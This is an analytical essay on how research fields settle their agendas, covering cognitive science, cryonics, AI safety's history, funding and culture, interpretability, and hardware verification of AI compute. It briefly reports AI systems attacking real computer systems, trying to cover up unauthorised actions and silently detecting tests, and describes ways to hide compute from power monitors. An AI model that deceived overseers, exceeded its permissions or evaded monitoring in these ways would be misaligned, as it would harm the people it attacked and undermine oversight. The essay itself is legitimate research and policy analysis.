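Every count puts psychology well ahead of all other fields by the 2000s, but the size of its lead depends on the method. Gentner looked at the first two issues of the journal in each decade and found that psychologists' share of authors rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. She also reports Richard Cooper's figures for submissions, which put psychology's share at 78 per cent in 2002–2006 and about 71 per cent in 2015–2019, while the share for AI and computer science fell from about 25 to 12 per cent. Goldstone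 (2006), in *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*, found psychology listed as a field on only 51 per cent of submissions in 2005.

Nobody seems to have planned this. Bender estimates that psychologists who might submit a paper outnumber anthropologists by a factor of ten or a hundred. Many AI researchers moved to industry, where they had no need to think about human minds. Gentner also blames the journal's reviewers, who kept asking for experiments on people even when a paper presented a good computer simulation. Reviewers find it easier to recognise excellent work in their own discipline, so the more psychologists there are, the more psychology papers get accepted. This is the popularity effect from the urn model, except that psychology also had a much larger supply of researchers outside cognitive science.

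Anthropology comes closest to passing the test for lock-in. *Current Perspectives on Cognitive Diversity* says that most cognitive scientists don't consider it relevant to ask whether culture affects how people think, largely because the field began by assuming that cognition is universal. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Research in Small-Scale Societies* puts more weight on the dominance of psychologists, who look for general laws of behaviour. The two explanations are hard to separate, and both describe a barrier to anthropological work. The success of Edwin Hutchins's paper on "cognitive ecology" suggests that the neglected work was worth doing, as it takes an anthropological approach and is one of the ten most cited papers in *Topics in Cognitive Science*. But anthropologists also had their own reasons for staying away, including worries about how others might use comparisons between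 cultures.

Bender found that 13 of the 42 themed collections in *Topics in Cognitive Science* between 2009 and 2018 included anthropological work. Its editors deliberately recruit from outside the mainstream, while those of *Cognitive Science* mostly choose from submissions. The imbalance between disciplines therefore seems fairly easy to reduce if someone is responsible for doing so.

Other founding assumptions weakened without special help. The first cognitive scientists thought the mind handled symbols, much as a conventional computer program does. In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled thinking with artificial neural networks, disputed this. The argument was bitter, but the journal published their papers, and cognitive scientists came to accept a wider range of theories. In *The cognitive (r)evolution*, Carollo, Fong and colleagues (2025) analysed 13,414 documents that mention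 cognitive science in their title, abstract or keywords. They found an emphasis on theories and models across the literature and, in work since 2000, a stronger interest in physiology, which they attribute to new technology.

The founders' broad objective has therefore lasted, but their methods and mix of disciplines have not. Inviting the right mixture of people to the first workshop may not be enough to protect a young field's variety, because later recruits come from whichever neighbouring disciplines are largest and most interested. In AI verification, for example, computer security can supply many more people than the history of arms control.

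### Fields that alienated their neighbours

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, the two fields in Muehlhauser's sample that hardly grew, had determined founders and some philanthropic money. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Only about 250 people had been preserved this way when Muehlhauser wrote, half a century after the practice began. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom.

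Advocates of both ideas sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the scientists in the closest fields, cryobiology and chemistry. Those scientists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected it was bringing in large sums of money. According to one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels.

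Drexler even lost control of the name of his field, nanotechnology. When the US government began spending heavily on nanotechnology in the early 2000s, the money went to chemistry and materials science, and officials largely left him out. Most of what people now call nanotechnology has little to do with the machines he proposed.

Muehlhauser is very unsure how much the hostility mattered. Perhaps neither idea was feasible, in which case scientists in neighbouring fields were right to stay away and politeness would have changed little. But a young field usually has to recruit from neighbouring fields, and if its founders insult the scientists there, it may have nobody to check its work.

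## The record of AI safety as a field

AI safety is about 25 years old, long enough to compare its first agenda with its present one. The first was close to philosophy. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal, and that nobody would be able to stop it. Bostrom's best-known example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. His Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005. In 2013 MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematics, hoping to work out how an ideal agent would reason before anyone built a powerful one. Researchers call this work *agent foundations*.

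### The first methods lost ground

A writer on LessWrong, an online forum where many of the field's researchers post, has compiled a list of 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026. It covers 129 people and organisations and includes foundings, papers, grants and public statements. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of the events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical research, mostly on real AI systems, rose to about 60 per cent.

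Those percentages make the decline look steeper than it was. The list has only nine events for the first period, so 67 per cent is six events. It has 82 for the last period, excluding grants, so 6 per cent is about five. Foundational work seems to have stayed roughly the same size while the rest of the field grew. The compiler also warns that the counts partly reflect how hard someone looked, because the list covers recent years in much more detail.

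The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. In the same year MIRI gave up its original technical research, with its main problems unsolved, to work on communications and policy. But agent foundations, the founders' style of work, still attracts people as a specialty within a much larger field. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to pick an open problem "whose language already feels like home", and directs them to a conference and a collection of computer-checked proofs.

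Another early method became so widely used that most work on it now happens outside the field. In 2017 a group including the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike showed how to train an AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours they preferred. Companies now use methods derived from it to train nearly every commercial chatbot. The compiler's keyword search found 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025 on the method and related techniques, few of which their authors would describe as safety research.

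The field's main funders also changed. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the main early funder of AI safety. Its spending on technical work rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. Of the $43.2 million it spent in 2017, $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI. According to the list's compiler, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when Britain and then several other countries set up AI safety institutes. That lead is a little uncertain, because some of the government figures are announced budgets that officials may not have spent yet. Over the whole period, the individual grants on the list still add up to more from philanthropies (about $415 million) than from governments (about $339 million).

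The new funders brought different priorities. Evaluations, which test what an AI model can do and how it behaves, had no grants of their own on the list before 2024. They have since received about $97 million, mostly from government bodies. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. As with the conservative legal movement, new money went to new groups, so priorities could shift without philanthropists changing their minds.

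### The question survived

The founders' question has lasted much better than their methods. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose authors included the later Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, turned the early worries into five problems that engineers could study. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) matches several of them to their philosophical sources. Roytburg and Miller link reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted, to Yudkowsky's stories of machines that pursue their goals deceptively. They trace scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, to Bostrom's writing on superintelligence.

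How central that question is depends on where one draws the field's boundary. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, an ordinary engineering concern. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", covered the founders' subjects, such as whether an AI would let people correct it. However, the review left out posts on forums such as LessWrong, where the founding community did much of its writing, and the search ended in November 2023. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that defining AI safety as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI doesn't fit how the field's researchers and organisations talk about their work.

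AI safety's agenda could reflect lock-in, but researchers did not neglect the obvious alternative question of how to reduce the harm that AI already does, for example through biased decisions about loans or jobs. They study it in AI ethics, a separate field of about the same size. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 conference papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety between 2020 and 2025.

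The case for the founders' question has also grown stronger. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Twenty years ago, such behaviour existed only in thought experiments. The question seems to have lasted largely on its merits, although the people asking it are still a fairly closed group.

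### A close community

In 2024 Ahmed and colleagues published a study of the field's culture, covering four places where the community recruits people or produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, hold these activities together. They call the result an "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what is true. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues describe close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation, and see a risk that everyone comes to think alike.

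Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy hosted part of the project. The study describes well how the community works, but all four of its sites were places where one would expect to find a community. It did not examine a comparison group, such as AI ethics, in the same depth, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually close-knit.

A 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving suggests that early organisations were still shaping careers. Coefficient Giving asked 329 people working on catastrophic risks, or likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent listed an organisation or programme its team was funding among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group, and 11 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through its own grantees and ran the survey itself, so the figures probably overstate its influence. Even so,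 the essays and fiction of one founder, Yudkowsky, were still bringing people into the field after two decades.

Roytburg and Miller measured the division between safety and ethics. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers from 102,329 at 12 conferences. They then built a network of 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking people who had written together. About 83 per cent of the links joined people in the same camp. The network was less divided when they shuffled the labels or rewired the links at random. Five per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. Removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of links within a camp to about 90 per cent.

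The headline figure probably exaggerates the split. By the study's own labels, 51 per cent of the authors in the network were "mixed", meaning their papers used terms from both lists. Comparison with random chance is also a weak test, since almost any two specialisms would look divided by that standard. Because the data start in 2020, they can't show whether the founders of each field caused the gap or it opened later. They do show that the two fields are connected through a small number of people, so the connection would be easy to lose.

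*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, explains how the AI safety community can keep outsiders at a distance without meaning to. It reported that Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Staff move between the funders, the non-profits and the AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on the subject professionally isn't enough.

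Researchers gave Transformer sensible reasons for avoiding conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. But David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, found that one reason people gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This is worrying because Kang and colleagues found that inward-looking biomedical subfields were more likely to collapse. The Transformer article also cites a paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, to ape-language research 50 years ago, when committed researchers read too much into what the animals did.

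The community may be opening up. Governments now pay for much of the work, and the LessWrong list records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

### How newcomers learn the field

MATS has become one of the main ways into the field. A newcomer spends 12 weeks on a research project with an experienced mentor. MATS says about 75 per cent of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months with full funding. It chooses them based on their mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of their work. The summer 2026 programme was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists mentors from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and several non-profits.

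Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and 126 offers, or 5.7 per cent of applications. Applicants could choose more than one track, so one person can appear in several rows of MATS's table.

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share receiving an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
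| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track, so MATS is mostly training people in the kind of work that displaced the founders' methods. Only six had chosen compute infrastructure, the track closest to hardware verification.

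MATS's scoring of empirical applicants also favoured people already close to an existing agenda. Research skills counted for 50 per cent of the score, technical skills for 35 and soft skills for 15. MATS then multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the mentors they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant.

Suppose two applicants both score 8 out of 10 on everything, but one has directly relevant experience and the other comes from a distant field. The first gets a total of 8 and the second gets 0.5 × 0.6 × 8 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.4. Even with a 10 for research skills, the second would only reach 7. This penalty is reasonable for mentors who need help with a project that starts in June. But in March's model of organisations, recruits from elsewhere are useful because they know different things, and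 this formula filters many of them out.

Employers also tend to favour people who work on established agendas. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said the field lacked senior people who could supervise others, so they hired those who needed little supervision and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. The technical organisations mostly wanted "Iterators", who can run experiments quickly on an established agenda. MATS noted that people who set new agendas might be worth more to the field, and many of the organisations expected to want more of them within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

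Fellows also value the contacts they make. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply.

Some critics say this system trains too narrow a range of people. By one 2025 count, only three of the more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety were for people other than researchers, though many people in the field think managers and policy specialists are in shorter supply. A critic on LessWrong objected instead to the choice of research, arguing that AI systems would soon do much of the work MATS was training people for, and that MATS should teach more people to find flaws in other people's research.

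MATS replied that it supports a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that might succeed in different circumstances. Its examples included interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, theories of how goals form in AI systems, and governance. MATS has since added tracks, including two for autumn 2026. Apollo Research is the strongest evidence for the reply. Hobbhahn took part in MATS in 2023, concluded that nobody was testing AI models for the kind of deception that worried him, and founded Apollo to do it. He says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

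MATS's research portfolio is limited to what its 100 mentors work on. Xing and colleagues found that few students leave their mentors' topics, which suggests that MATS could cover many agendas and still produce few new ones. For outsiders to check this, MATS would need to publish how many fellows later work on topics their mentors did not.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network works by taking it apart. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, which respond with varying strength to whatever the network is processing. A 2021 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes that paper and describes its original promise,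 which was to explain harmful behaviour and perhaps predict it in models nobody had built yet.

#### A sudden growth in papers

The LessWrong compiler's search found about 34 papers on mechanistic interpretability from 2020, 69 from 2021, 257 from 2024 and 657 from 2025. The number of researchers grew from a handful to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

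Critics think a few influential people caused this growth. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", Transformer reported. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane explanation in 2024: students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and "There is free pizza." Researchers in language processing, an older academic field, complained that the newcomers kept reinventing existing methods.

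Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly argued for interpretability, partly because he thinks developers who could see inside a model might be able to block every trick for extracting dangerous information from it. Olah leads Anthropic's interpretability research, and Nanda learned the subject from him there before moving to DeepMind and mentoring MATS fellows. The students of one founder, Olah, and their own students could account for a good part of the field.

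The evidence against grantmakers is weaker. The list contains only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, and the compiler estimates that the subject gets about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from that amount. Much of the money came through other routes, such as company salaries and the general grants that support MATS. Between 2021 and 2025, interpretability papers increased about 9.5 times, while the compiler's count of all AI safety papers increased nearly 11 times, from 351 to 3,813. The comparison is rough because the searches used different terms, but it doesn't suggest that interpretability crowded out everything else.

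#### Disappointing features

The early researchers soon found that many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in a network that recognised images, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each one. If so, studying neurons one at a time would not separate those concepts. So researchers trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to translate the activity of the first into a much longer list of "features", with only a few active at any time. They hoped each feature would stand for one concept a person could recognise.

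Sparse autoencoders found many recognisable features but proved awkward to use. In June 2026 researchers at Anthropic explained that even a short conversation could activate thousands to millions of features, many of them "boring" ones about grammar or particular words. DeepMind's team had already reported negative results from trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They would instead work directly on safety problems and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda described a case in which Anthropic wanted to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity worked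 better than more complicated methods.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had moved from trying to understand networks fully to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers who only read a model's output will miss more of it.

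The team has also moved on to new tools. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one that uses two language models. The first describes a network's internal state in ordinary words, and the second tries to reconstruct the state from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions. When Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

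#### One example of a car

Nick Cammarata, who had helped Olah start the research, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had abandoned neurons for a bad reason. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. According to the paper, the original case for superposition rested on a single circuit, in which a car detector seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car signal among them for later neurons to use. But no later neuron uses that combination, and Cammarata knows of no second published example.

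Cammarata also found that much of the confusion in the old image network came from ordinary faults in its design. With a better design, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neuron responses examined in a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata began at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, that neurons are active only occasionally, have jobs that a person can describe briefly, and behave predictably.

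These recent results come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in them. OpenAI has been discussing buying or partnering with the company, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The LessWrong post calls the work well thought through, but points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

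If Cammarata is right, the episode closely resembles the first years of test-ban seismology, when experts chose a method on the evidence of one explosion. Direct study of neurons was a neglected alternative, and the new results are a good sign that it was worth pursuing. A barrier to that work is harder to find. Nobody refused to fund or publish it, and some researchers carried on with it. Most had accepted an early argument and built their tools on it. They may also have been partly right at the time, because later networks are easier to interpret. This looks like premature convergence that lasted about six years, and there isn't enough evidence of a barrier to call it lock-in.

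### Who made the corrections

In the biomedical subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, new ideas came mostly from outsiders, and only after a leading scientist had died. In AI safety, the leaders have often changed course themselves. MIRI gave up its original programme. Nanda, one of the best-known advocates of reverse-engineering networks, now thinks the most ambitious version of that work is "probably dead", and one of the people who introduced superposition has published the most detailed case against the evidence for it. Frequent experiments probably help, because other researchers can see when a method fails on a real model. Agent foundations had no such test, and MIRI took about a decade to leave it.

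Corrections led by a few people also carry a risk, because others may follow them. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the field's most influential, moved towards near-term uses within about a year of each other. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a clear purpose in advance, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its use within ten years.

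Researchers outside those teams have continued to work on the older methods. At the end of 2025, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 people were working full-time on pragmatic interpretability. It listed 44 items from that year on sparse autoencoders and related methods, and three on the pragmatic approach. The difference may just reflect a delay, since students take time to finish projects their mentors have lost interest in. For now, though, researchers are still testing several incompatible ideas about how to study a neural network.

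## AI hardware verification in 2026: its founders, its funders and its first agreed design

Suppose two rival governments agree that their largest data centres will run only AI models that have passed certain safety tests. Each has to convince the other that it is complying, without handing over its models, which may be among its most valuable secrets. A government is a prover when it makes this claim about its own data centres, and a verifier when it checks the other's.

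Inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were being used for by walking round the building, because a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing. Amodo gives three examples of claims they might need to check: that certain chips only run finished models and don't train new ones, that a running model is the one that passed the tests, and that a training run uses the agreed code and data.

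*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the verifier's work into two tasks. One is to confirm that the models and outputs a prover declares were produced as claimed and have the required properties. The other is to make sure that known data centres are doing no undeclared work and that no hidden data centres exist. Most of the field's technical methods concern what happens inside a known data centre.

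### How the methods work

Recomputation is the most direct method. The prover keeps a record of everything the data centre computes and gives the verifier a *hash* of each record, a short code that changes if anybody alters the record. The verifier later picks records at random, and a secure cluster of computers repeats the work. If 1 per cent of the records are false, one random check has a 99 per cent chance of missing them, but 300 checks have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰). A verifier can therefore detect a fairly small share of false records while repeating a tiny part of the work.

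Rerunning a computation rarely gives exactly the same result, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the checker first compares hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the records, then accepts a rerun's result if it differs from the original by less than a set tolerance. A larger tolerance would make cheating easier, so much of the research aims to make runs repeatable. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that does this for inference (running a finished model).

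*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, proposes a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, which could catch the results of undeclared work as they leave. A passive splitter copies the light in each optical fibre, and a device hashes the copied traffic. The verifier sees only the hashes, but can demand that the prover send the data behind any of them to a secure cluster for checking. A prover could still run undeclared work but would find it hard to get the results out of the building.

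When the design needs random numbers, the two sides generate them jointly with a digital coin toss, so neither has to trust the other's processor. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave open how to guard the site against secret communication equipment.

Power meters work from outside the computers, so the prover can't change a reading by changing software. Every operation uses energy, but some kinds use much more than others. Suppose a prover declares 100 units of work, and honest work of that kind could use anything from 1 to 1.5 units of energy each. If the prover does it at the cheapest rate, it uses 100 units of energy, though a reading of 150 would still look honest. The spare 50 would cover 50 units of hidden work at the same rate. In general, leaving out overheads such as idle power:

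Most hidden work = (highest − lowest energy cost of declared work) × amount declared ÷ energy cost of hidden work

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a power reading could miss, given that the work must also fit on the machine, and measures this limit on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in the time at its declared settings. A schedule designed for the study to evade the power meter hid at least 41 per cent. The limit fell to 5.9 per cent only when the verifier could also repeat the declared work and knew much more about how the chips were running.

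Meters are better at recognising training than at counting operations, because thousands of chips training one model work in step and the building's power use follows their rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a data centre that claimed to be doing only inference. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, their method caught at least 96 per cent of runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. They also tried eight ways of hiding it, and one worked. It concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs hidden this way. In small experiments, training an equally good model while hiding it this way took roughly two to four times as much computing. The results are encouraging, but nobody knows yet whether they hold in a real data centre.

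At the May workshop, Baker proposed checking for undeclared models through a machine's memory. The largest models take up several terabytes, so a verifier could rule them out by showing that the memory is full of something else. The verifier might fill the memory with random data and then ask for parts of it back, or ask for proof that the prover has erased the memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several ways of proving erasure. One wipes the whole memory and has a mathematical proof of security, but it is the slowest and may suit only devices with little memory. A faster one wipes only a small fraction. Two others are as fast as possible but have no proof of security. AI servers have a lot of memory, so the trade-off between speed and proven security could decide whether Baker's proposal is practical.

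Some recent chips already on sale offer confidential computing, which means they can run a program in an encrypted area and sign a statement identifying the program. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions give limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip and mostly can't handle the largest models.

Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted chip, but producing one has usually taken many orders of magnitude longer than the calculation it verifies. Research groups have narrowed the gap in the past two years, and proofs that keep pace with a leading model now look plausible within a few years. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) argues that better hardware could reduce the overhead most.

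The most ambitious method, usually called FlexHEG, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The guarantee processor would check claims about the chip's work and could also enforce rules. If anyone tried to open the case, it would wipe the keys the chip uses to sign its statements.

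Each method asks the two sides to trust something different.

| Method | The verifier has to trust | The prover has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | The secure cluster, and the completeness of the records | That the cluster leaks nothing |
| Network taps | That every cable has a working tap | That the taps send out only hashes |
| Power sensing | The meter, and a separate check that the declared work really ran | That the readings give away no secrets |
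| Memory challenges | Its own estimate of the machine's memory and speed | That the challenges can't read anything else |
| Confidential computing | The chip's maker and its handling of the keys | The same company |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | The same mathematics |
| Guarantee processor | Whoever made the processor and its case | That it has no back door and nobody can misuse it to disable chips |

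The rows that depend on a company are a serious problem for rival states, since an American or Chinese chipmaker answers to one of the two governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore combines six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others: security features on the chip, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. States could start the last three with relatively little preparation, but their success depends on how loyal employees are to the party that is cheating.

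### From a paper to racks of chips

Amodo traces the field to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues on how AI developers could support their claims in general. It covered audits and software as well as hardware. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit narrowed the subject to rules on large training runs, and proposed that chips occasionally save fingerprints of the model they are training so that an inspector could compare them with the developer's account of the run. Most of the long reports that followed were written with agreements between states in mind.

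Brundage also co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* with Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and Lennart Heim, all then at RAND, and Oliver Marks of the University of Bristol. They drew on 18 interviews with experts and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expected that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress.

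The other large report of 2025 was *Verification for International AI Governance*, from Oxford. In it, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is less certain, reporting that experts' estimates for verification built into the hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars, before production at scale, to "total impossibility".

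By 2026 Amodo had a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also ran a set of chips fitted with sensors for security research, which *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used. Shared equipment like this makes it easier for newcomers to enter the field, but it may also draw them towards whatever it measures, as chemical probes drew biologists to particular receptors.

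The field's questions have already shifted from developers' claims in general to training runs, then to treaties between states, and now increasingly to inference, while the people involved have changed less. These shifts are some evidence that the field's first paper did not fix its agenda.

### How often the same names recur

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that "barely 50" people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic measures. With so few people, the projects overlap heavily. Eleven publicly named people appear in at least two of nine settings where the field has taken shape: the 2020 paper, the FlexHEG report, the RAND and Oxford reports, the UN brief, the Berkeley workshop, the May workshop, the 2026 papers on taps and power by Cankaya, Kimpson and their colleagues, and the two mentoring programmes, MATS and SPAR.

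| Person | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mauricio Baker | RAND report, UN roundtable, May workshop, power papers, MATS mentor | 5 |
| Miles Brundage | 2020 paper, RAND report, Oxford report, UN roundtable | 4 |
| Gabriel Kulp | RAND report, Berkeley workshop, May workshop, SPAR mentor | 4 |
| Aaron Scher | Oxford report, UN roundtable, SPAR mentor | 3 |
| Aarne, Ammann, Cankaya, Dalrymple, Harack, Petrie, Trager | Two settings each | 2 |

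The overlap matters most for the UN brief, because readers might take it for an independent opinion. Fifteen people took part in the roundtable behind it, and six of them had written or would later write one of the field's other main documents. Dalrymple and Ammann, who helped design FlexHEG, also reviewed the brief. This count misses anyone who attended a workshop but isn't named in a public summary, and without a similar count for another young field it's hard to say whether this much overlap is unusual. Still, governments that ask for several expert opinions on AI verification should expect to hear from some of the same people.

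Training programmes connect the same researchers. Naci Cankaya entered the field by doing research under Scher at SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme, and then under Baker at MATS, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Scher works at MIRI, which later published Cankaya's system design. Kimpson and Graham were also affiliated with MATS when they wrote about power meters with Baker. SPAR lists a project under Kulp on the physical signals that chips give off.

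Cankaya trained under Baker and works on the same question, but they disagree over the method. Cankaya's design depends on retrofitting, which Baker's would avoid. This is closer to healthy disagreement than the overlap of names would suggest.

MATS's autumn 2026 programme is somewhat broader. Its systems security track has several streams on verification, including Baker's, one on confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs, and one on physical signals from data centre equipment. For this track, MATS asks for depth in security or systems work and prefers, but does not require, machine-learning experience. Past fellows have come from chip design, cryptography and government security. A field that recruits this way will have people who can break its designs, but probably fewer who understand treaties.

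### Who pays

IFP estimates that one rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million and that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Longview's call, worth at most $10 million, could therefore not have paid for such a cluster.

Longview Philanthropy also set conditions that favoured certain designs. Proposals had to work on current hardware, "specifically leading Nvidia GPUs". Longview wanted mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years, and preferred software updates and add-on devices to anything that needed a new chip. These conditions were sensible for a funder that wanted results soon, and they weren't absolute, since the call also offered to help start an organisation to build FlexHEGs.

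The call's top priorities included proving where a chip is and slowing down chips that lack a valid licence. Both would help the United States enforce its export controls, which is a different purpose from letting two rivals check each other. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a mechanism that started as a way of enforcing American rules was suitable for a treaty. The call's other priorities, limits on the data leaving a machine and analogue sensors, fit mutual checking better.

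Longview also chose to concentrate on those who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. It ignored ordinary companies that aren't looking for ways to break rules, and judged that nobody could stop a state that tampers openly.

The Future of Life Institute started the Berkeley workshop, and two of its staff, including Petrie, attended. Coefficient Giving contributes through its incubator. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety ran the May workshop. IFP also invited proposals on verification, offering each winner a $10,000 fee and help finding further funding.

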